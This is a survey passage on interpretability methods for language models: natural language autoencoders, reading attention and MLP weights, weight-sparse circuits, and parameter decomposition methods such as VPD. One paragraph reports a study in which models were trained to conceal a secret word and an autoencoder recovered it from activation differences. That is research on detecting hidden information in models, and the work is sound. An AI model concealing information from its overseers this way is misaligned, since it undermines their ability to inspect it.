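| Model | Properties identified | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
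|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 |

The descriptions were useful for prediction even though the source text supported fewer than a quarter of their claims. Some unsupported claims may still be true of the activation. For example, an activation may represent "rabbit" as a planned rhyme before the word appears in the text, and a judge would count a description of that plan as unsupported. This doesn't explain the invented names and quotations.

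More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved.

They also show that a description can add true information without raising the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly says that it is one of the first two. Those two average to zero, so the best prediction of length 1 still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description. Their alternative gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. Knowing that the activation is one of the first two then helps, so the description earns a reward. NLAs trained this way kept most of the gains in usefulness, with a smaller increase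 in unsupported claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code between the two parts, such as information in the sentence order. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But a paraphrase would keep the name "Jungjong", so the test can't rule out false claims that serve as labels.

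Other checks help a reader decide which claims to trust. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify. Researchers have to assume that the same patterns hold for unverifiable claims about what the model is thinking. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise argues for judging each claim separately, but its standard covers only whether the claim is true of the activation, not whether the model later uses that information.

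A description can also be true but uninformative because it only restates the prompt. NLA descriptions sometimes quote the text word for word. They can't reproduce all of it, because the training contexts were longer than the descriptions, but a partial copy may be enough to answer many test questions. A better test uses information that the text doesn't state. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from each trained model's and gave the difference to an NLA, which revealed the word for most of the models.

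*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces further tests of this kind for Qwen3-8B. In one, the model had to judge a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period of a book. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate with NLA descriptions of a few activations than with the text itself. The activations therefore seem to contain information that the model can't readily report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the test is suitable only for weaker models.

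Another test measured whether the NLA's description could help explain a model's mistake. Qwen received 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it answered the last question incorrectly, a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the mark had caused the error. The researchers could check the judge's decision because they had also asked the question without the mark. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and scores for identifying a book's period eventually fell even as reconstruction kept improving.

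Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt. They cite a study in which several methods, including NLAs, did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior.

They had more success reducing false claims. For the last 50 steps of training, they added a reward for claims that a language model could verify against the text and a penalty for claims it could show to be false. Accuracy rose substantially, with little harm to performance on most other tests. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is one way to avoid false claims.

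## Reading weight matrices directly

Nearly all the evidence so far came from running a network on particular inputs. An explanation derived from the weights alone would also cover inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers have come close to such an explanation for a few tiny networks and some parts of larger ones.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head's four weight matrices always act in two pairs. If xᵢ is the residual stream at the current position and xⱼ the residual stream at an earlier one, then

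score = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

vector copied from j = W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The query-key product W_QK decides where the head looks, and the output-value product W_OV decides what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with attention layers but no MLPs. In a model with one such layer, the residual stream that enters the head is just the token embeddings (leaving position aside), so the matrices become tables about tokens:

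W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

W_U W_OV W_E

W_E is the embedding and W_U is the unembedding. The first table gives the score between every pair of tokens. The second shows how attending to one token changes the logit of every possible next token.

The tables can explain odd mistakes. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The head must then also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in", because what it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on which later token is attending. Elhage and colleagues often found errors like this.

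With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers also looked for summaries. A head that copies should raise the logit of the token it attends to. A rough sign of copying is that the second table has mostly positive eigenvalues, which means that some groups of tokens raise their own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. The measure isn't proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to that of a giant linear regression, in that the algorithm is no longer mysterious but is far too large for a person to keep in mind.

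### How induction heads work

With two attention layers, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. In the earlier "Harriet Quimby" example, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token, so at "Quimby" it adds a copy of "Harriet" to the residual stream. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its key for "Quimby" partly from that copy. At the second "Harriet", the query matches this key, so the head attends to "Quimby".

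The part of the score that does the matching is

e(tᵢ)ᵀ W_QK W_prev e(tⱼ₋₁)

where e(t) is the embedding of token t, W_QK belongs to the induction head, and W_prev is the output-value product of the previous-token head. If the explanation is right, this product should give high scores when the two tokens are the same, and the induction head's own output-value table should copy. Elhage and colleagues found strongly positive eigenvalues in both places for all the induction heads in their model. They had first noticed these heads partly because the matching product was unusually large, but a large product could just as easily have had negative eigenvalues.

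They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, although ordinary word patterns could not help.

This analysis leaves out the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also interact with MLPs, so the analysis can explain less than the remaining third.

### MLP weights as keys and values

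Without its biases, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + …

where f is the activation function. For each neuron, k is the vector of incoming weights and v is the vector of outgoing weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call these the key and the value, because the key responds to a pattern and the value is what the layer then adds.

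They studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. To interpret a value, they multiplied it by the output embedding, much as the logit lens does with an activation, and ranked the tokens. For one neuron in layer 15, the top token was "part". In 92% of the 50 training passages that activated the neuron most, the next word was "part", as in "owing in large part".

Few neurons were this clear. Geva and colleagues checked how often a value's top token matched the next token in the passage that most activated its key. The rate was close to zero in the first ten layers and rose to 3.5% in the upper ones, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. An exact match on one passage is a strict test, so some of the values that failed it may still be meaningful. Of the 100 values that favored their top token most strongly, 46 matched at least one of their key's 50 top passages.

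The keys were easier to interpret, but only with the help of data. For each of 160 keys, graduate students read the 25 passages that activated it most and found at least one pattern, such as text ending in a range of times. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not directly give the layer's output, because hundreds of neurons are active at once. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

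In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the projection onto the vocabulary to keys and attention matrices. A key reads from the residual stream instead of writing to it, so they inserted the embedding matrix and its inverse between the residual stream and the key, which leaves their dot product unchanged. They then treated the key times the inverse as a list of token scores. In practice, they used the transpose of the embedding matrix in place of the inverse, because the highest-scoring tokens then represent the whole vector better. They also ignored biases and normalization.

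When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews, the weight changes, projected onto the vocabulary, corresponded to words that express opinions about films. They also transferred the weights of a fine-tuned classifier into a different model through the vocabulary. In 30% of cases, the resulting model classified film reviews with 70% accuracy without further training. The projection therefore preserves some of what the weights do, but usually not enough to rebuild the classifier.

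### Singular directions

Researchers who tried these projections on GPT-2 in 2022 found that most single neurons gave lists with no clear theme. They had more success with the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the direction v is in the input, multiplies that by the singular value σ, and writes the result along u. The pieces are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. The v directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u directions. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, the researchers judged about 70% to 80% of the top 50 directions to be clearly interpretable. An MLP matrix in that model has 1,024 directions, so this figure covers only the most favorable few percent. *Small Singular Values Matter* finds signs of learning among the smallest singular values too.

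The directions may also be arbitrary. For example, a matrix that leaves every two-dimensional vector unchanged has two singular values of 1, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are valid directions, but so is any other perpendicular pair. When two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights can mix their directions. If a network uses superposition, no set of perpendicular directions could match all its features.

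### A network that adds with sines and cosines

The best-known full explanation of a trained network is of a one-layer transformer that does addition modulo 113, where the count starts again from 0 after 112. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked it out in 2023. The network uses a strategy based on Fourier transforms, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. Sharkey and colleagues cite this strategy as an example of a method that researchers understood only in retrospect.

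The embedding places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency w, the number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). The middle of the network approximately multiplies the coordinates of a and b to get the angle of their sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights then combine these with the coordinates of each possible answer c:

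cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

This score is largest when c is the right answer. For example, in addition modulo 5 with w = 72°, a = 3 and b = 4, the coordinates are (−0.81, −0.59) for 3 and (0.31, −0.95) for 4, and the formulas give (−0.81, 0.59) for the sum. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network answers 2, which is 7 − 5.

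With 113 numbers, one circle barely separates the right answer from its closest competitors. At the lowest frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from about five frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer. The pattern is visible in the weights, because a Fourier transform of the embedding matrix is large at only a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also used activations and ablations to confirm the explanation.

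Those extra checks matter, because circles in the embedding don't determine the algorithm. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that start from the same kind of circles but average the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. Their scores have the form

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

The right answer still gets the highest score, but the size of that score now depends on how far apart a and b are. In the modulo 5 example, 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2. The first algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in all three cases, while the second gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. Zhong and colleagues called the first algorithm the clock and the second the pizza. Small changes to a network's design, such as how freely its attention can vary, affected which algorithm it learned.

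### Why this rarely scales

The attention tables and the addition network are unusually easy cases. In most networks, activation functions come between the matrices, so researchers can't simply multiply the weights together. Consider a network with two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Here y is the absolute value of x, but multiplying each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0, which suggests that x has no effect. The correct result depends on which neurons are active, and n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive.

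Superposition adds connections that have no purpose, which researchers call interference weights. In the earlier example with three color directions in a plane, a neuron that reads red has a weight of 1 from red and −1/2 from both green and blue. Judging by the weights alone, a reader would think the neuron compares red with the other colors, but it may only be detecting red.

They do little harm if the colors rarely appear together, but the weights don't show how often that happens. A small weight on a common input may matter more than a large weight on an input that never occurs. The cross-layer transcoders described earlier have the same problem. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the weights between transcoder latents are noisy, which is why attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time.

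### Networks designed to be easier to read

One response is to change the activation function. A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums together instead of applying a ReLU:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each output is then a sum of products of two inputs, which a single table of weights describes exactly. For example, (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) equals x₁² − x₂², so the table has 1 for x₁ with itself, −1 for x₂ with itself and 0 for the mixed pair. The eigenvectors of such a table show which input patterns raise or lower the output. In 2024 Michael Pearce and colleagues used them to find stroke-like patterns in networks that classify handwritten digits, and to construct inputs that fool the networks, using only the weights. They also identified small circuits in language models. But most existing models don't have bilinear layers, and the softmax in attention is still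 nonlinear.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used standard layers but forced most weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each requiring the model to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other component was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

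One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's signal as its value to copy the mark's type. The main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could trace this circuit without task data. They are less hopeful about a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested, because its components have over a thousand other connections.

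That second circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. As predicted, the model failed on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model.

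The small circuits can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found smaller circuits in sparse models on most of the tasks tried, but showed that the pruning method can find a circuit even for a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". In another test, the prompts used for pruning always contained one male and one female name, and the right pronoun matched the first. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, apparently because they picked the opposite of the second name's gender. These results are evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse training.

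Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight at a time to zero, had a language model write a short rule for when this changed the predictions, and tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the resulting increase in loss, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. One weight mattered almost only at the words "import" and "from".

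Rules held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in another, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so they would miss more abstract roles. They also describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Another approach leaves the original network unchanged and learns a new way to divide its weights into parts.

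### Proving accuracy from the weights

The strictest test of an explanation is whether it can support a mathematical proof about the network. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried this with small attention-only transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Running such a network on every possible input would prove how accurate it is, without any understanding of how it works. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. A proof that uses an explanation of the network should be shorter.

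Suppose the query-key table shows that each number's score is at least 2 higher than that of the next smaller number, whatever token is attending. Each smaller number then gets at most e⁻², or 0.135, times as much attention as the largest. With three smaller numbers, the largest gets at least

1/(1 + 3 × 0.135) ≈ 0.71

of the attention. Suppose the output-value table also shows that attending fully to a number puts its logit at least 10 above every other, and never favors one logit over another by more than 12. If nothing else affects the output, the right answer must win by at least

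0.71 × 10 − 0.29 × 12 ≈ 3.6

This proof covers every list by checking two tables of 4,096 entries each. But if the gap between scores were 1 instead of 2, the guaranteed attention would fall to 0.48 and the bound to about −1.5, and the proof would fail even if the network answered every list correctly.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starts. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of each matrix that the explanation didn't cover. A proof has to account for the largest error this part could cause, and these worst cases add up across matrices, even though the actual errors may mostly cancel out.

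## Splitting weights into components

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into perpendicular parts without using the network's inputs. Parameter decomposition also writes the weights as a sum of parts, but it looks for parts of which only a few matter on any one input.

For a matrix that doubles every two-dimensional vector, singular value decomposition allows either of these splits (semicolons separate the rows):

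[2 0; 0 2] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 2]

[2 0; 0 2] = [1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 1]

If every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split is better, because each input needs only one part. The second split would need both parts for an input such as (2, 0), which is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the inputs are instead multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split is better.

### What the parts have to satisfy

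A good decomposition has four properties. The parts add up to the original weights. Few of them are necessary on any one input. Removing the unnecessary ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, does not change the output. Each part is also as simple as possible, since otherwise a single part containing the whole network would qualify.

Requiring that unnecessary parts be removable in any combination is much stricter than requiring only that they be removable all together. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight of 1, and a decomposition splits that weight into 1 + 5 − 5. For an input of 1, removing both the 5 and the −5 leaves the output at 1, so both parts count as unnecessary if they are only tested together. But removing only the 5 changes the output to −4, and removing only the −5 changes it to 6, so both are necessary under the stricter test. This counts against the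 decomposition, because a single part of 1 would do the same job.

Without the stricter test, a decomposition could be little more than a lookup table. For every training example, someone could invent a part that produces the right output by itself, then add one last part to make the total match the original weights. We would learn nothing from these parts about how the network computes. The stricter test rules this out because the output goes wrong when parts invented for other examples stay switched on. The test also lets explanations be combined. If one set of parts is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second input, the two sets together should work for both.

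### From attributions to adversarial search

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered for an input, ran the network with only the few highest-scoring parts, and trained those parts to reproduce the original output. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out that every part took as much memory as the whole network, that researchers had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need, and that gradient estimates of importance are often poor.

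Their stochastic method, from June 2025, splits each matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads along v and writes along u, as in singular value decomposition. But the directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that are in superposition.

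On each input, every subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that all of it is necessary. Trying every combination of removals is impossible, so a separate network learns to predict g. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.25 and r is 0.6, the mask is 0.7, so 70% of the subcomponent remains. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. The subcomponents have to reproduce the original output under these random masks, while a penalty pushes every g toward zero. Without the penalty, the predictor could simply call everything necessary. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tried, including two that had been very difficult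 for the attribution-based method.

Random masks can miss harmful combinations. Suppose ten supposedly unnecessary subcomponents each add 0.1 to a token's logit and ten others each subtract 0.1. The effects of random removals mostly cancel out, but removing only the ten that subtract raises the logit by 1. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that after training with random masks alone, a deliberate search could find masks that made the predictions worse than random. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also trains on masks chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.

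An unrestricted search would make the test too strict, though. In a network with superposition, unused subcomponents normally add a little interference that cancels out, and an adversary could keep only the interference that pushes in one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch when testing a decomposition, so that it has to find flaws that affect many texts.

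VPD minimizes a weighted sum of five losses:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_leftover

The first two losses measure how far the masked model's predictions are from the original's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predictions match. The importance loss adds up g^p over all subcomponents and averages over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the loss closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. The leftover loss is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. VPD treats this difference as an extra part that is never necessary, so the subcomponents and the extra part always add up to the original weights.

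The frequency loss discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. For each subcomponent and token it adds

g^p log₂(1 + n)

where n is the sum of g^p for that subcomponent over the batch. If every g is 0 or 1, a subcomponent needed on eight tokens costs 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Two subcomponents needed on four tokens each cost 8 log₂ 5 in total, or about 18.6. The importance loss is 8 in both cases, so only the frequency loss favors separating the two jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim that this is the best measure of simplicity, and finding a general one is still an open problem.

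### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding. Of the 38,912 initial subcomponents, 9,972 were still alive at the end, and on average 205 had an importance above zero at each token position.

The table shows how well the subcomponents predict text without the leftover part. "Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of its pretraining compute that the original model had used when it predicted text as well as the subcomponents do.

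| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Progress is slow near the end of training, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a lot of training. When the sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 replaced the activations of a single layer, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the compute, so 8% to 27% looks good for replacing nearly a whole model. But the models differ enormously in size, and the comparison assumes that both used their training compute about equally efficiently.

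Adversarial masks did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160. At 0.83, tokens drawn from the original model's predictions are typically a bit less than half as likely as before, and at 25 they are tens of billions of times less likely. Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents are therefore essential. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, for the reason given above, but they think much more is achievable. They don't know how much is needed before explanations of single inputs can be combined safely.

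Another experiment tested whether VPD splits one mechanism into many narrow ones when given more capacity. At capacities from half to four times that of the main run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens. The number of active transcoder latents, however, grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

VPD was less consistent across training runs than transcoders were. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each VPD subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, scored 0.81 when each covered a single layer and 0.61 when they wrote to several. VPD may not be finding a unique set of mechanisms, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that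 many decompositions may be equally faithful.

### Six subcomponents or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and searched for the smallest set of subcomponents sufficient for this prediction. They found that six were enough when they switched the rest off completely. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", mainly through the last attention layer. The other two respond to the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun.

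These six subcomponents gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original model's. But when an adversary could switch the other subcomponents back on in any combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six can produce the answer but can't suppress the pathways that favor other words. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, but the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443.

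As with the indirect-object circuit, a simple explanation passed the test of switching off everything else, even though it left out much of the relevant computation. The larger set isn't a full explanation either. Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients to estimate how strongly each subcomponent influenced the others on this prompt, but these estimates don't show what function connects the subcomponents, and they aren't enough to calculate the model's output.

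### Attention spread across heads

Earlier circuit research mostly treated each attention head as a unit, but a subcomponent of a query or key matrix can span all the heads in a layer. Leaving out the adjustment for position, the attention score in head h is

score = Σ (v_q·x)(u_q^h·u_k^h)(v_k·x′)

where x and x′ are the residual stream vectors at the current and earlier positions, and the sum runs over every pair of a query subcomponent q and a key subcomponent k. Each subcomponent has one read direction v but a separate piece of its write direction, u^h, for each head. The formula lets researchers divide a head's attention pattern into contributions from individual pairs.

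In the model's second layer, one of the six heads gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behavior to one query and one key subcomponent that were active on nearly every token and had substantial weights in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made almost no difference.

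Another pair has the narrower role of picking out phrases such as "it is". Its query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and its key subcomponent responds to "it". Most of this happens in one head, with a smaller contribution from a second. The pair sometimes mistakenly connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### How VPD compares with transcoders

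When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders with similar numbers of active parts. But VPD was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions too, and VPD's advantage disappeared. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

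These transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some that were trained only on the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they instead received activations containing errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. VPD's results were nearly the same either way. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust, but they still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99 when used together. Training on the final output seems to let transcoders find combinations that predict well without imitating each layer, which is a reason to test any replacement model in more than one way.

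### Editing the parts

If a subcomponent really is a connection in the network, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found one in the third layer's MLP that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction u with one that raises the logit of "o":

W′ = W + (u_o − u)vᵀ

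The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. LoRA fine-tuning on ten examples disturbed the nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, fine-tuning disturbed both less than the hand edit did. The researchers chose this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so the result doesn't show how often such edits would work.

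Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, made a more demanding edit in a 12-layer model. To save compute, they decomposed only the weights involved in processing chosen inputs. The subcomponents alone had to reproduce the model's predictions on those inputs, while one unrestricted leftover matrix per weight matrix handled everything else. They also included ordinary text in training because, without it, removing the subcomponents had large side effects.

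The experiment used the Python phrases "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents, some specific to one phrase. Swapping the write directions between two matched pairs made the model complete numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while most predictions on other text barely changed. The experiment tested only these two pairs. The result is better evidence than a good reconstruction, because training does not reward subcomponents for still working after a swap.

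Memorized phrases are easy to edit, however, and general knowledge would probably be harder. If several mechanisms do the same job, the subcomponents may capture only one and leave the others in the leftover matrix. The approach also works for broader subjects. For CSS, the code that styles web pages, it extracted 1,638 subcomponents from the four-layer model using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition.

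### Tying weights to activations

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argued that VPD doesn't work on larger models. VPD learns from the final output, so for a matrix deep in the network, the training signal has to pass through all the later layers. Their alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition, trains the subcomponents to reproduce the output of the matrix itself:

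Wx ≈ g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each g is 1 when its matching latent in a sparse autoencoder is active and 0 otherwise. The autoencoder also learns to reconstruct the residual stream at the same time, so each subcomponent of the weights is paired with a feature of the activations.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four passages on which a subcomponent was active and one intruder from another subcomponent, and asked it to find the intruder. Random guessing would score 0.20. The transcoder in the table was adapted to a single matrix. The last row ignores importance values of 0.1 or less, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend.

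| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

They also removed the subcomponents with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature. On Qwen-3-8B, this was 6.7 times as specific to that feature as removing random subcomponents, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. Even so, only about 5% of the total change was in the chosen feature.

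In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and found subcomponents that matched known roles in the indirect-object circuit. In one of the heads that reduce attention to the repeated name, removing a single query–key pair largely suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. They used the previously identified circuit to decide where to look. Some subcomponents were also less specific than the task requires. For example, one responded to the token after any name, not just after "John".

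The low scores are good evidence that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models, but they don't show that it can't. Cao and colleagues applied VPD to single matrices and gave the importance penalty the same weight in all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues report that this is one of the most sensitive settings and often needs tuning. A version that adjusted the penalty automatically did no better.

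Unlike VPD, the new method doesn't require that its subcomponents add up to the original weights, or that the inactive ones can be safely removed in any combination. It is closer to a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues show is a special case of their approach. The two had similar intruder scores on Qwen. When they also trained the transcoder to tolerate random removals, its score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. They still think this kind of training could make edits more reliable, but no one has yet combined it with readable subcomponents in a model the size of Qwen.

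## Whether single neurons can be read

Sparse dictionaries, transcoders and parameter decomposition all divide a network into new parts. Researchers turned to them largely because the network's own MLP neurons seemed too muddled to interpret one at a time. In several studies from 2026, researchers dispute this. If they are right, it is possible to study neurons directly without training a second model and worrying about whether it matches the first.

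### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things is in InceptionV1, an early image network, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability. The same year, an OpenAI project that automatically generated descriptions of neurons found that about 1.7% were interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project and was once convinced by this evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata cites both figures but argues that better tools and newer models give a very different picture.

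A low score can mean that a neuron has no clear meaning or that the method for describing it was poor. Both studies also used models with an older kind of neuron.

### What a gated neuron does

Most current language models use gated neurons, in a design called SwiGLU. Each neuron has two vectors of incoming weights instead of one:

g = w_gate·x

u = w_up·x

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g))

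The neuron then adds a × w_down to the residual stream. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. So g acts as a gate, and u determines the sign of the activation when g is positive. With g = 4, the activation is about 11.8 if u = 3 and about −11.8 if u = −3. With g = −4 and u = 3, it is only about −0.2.

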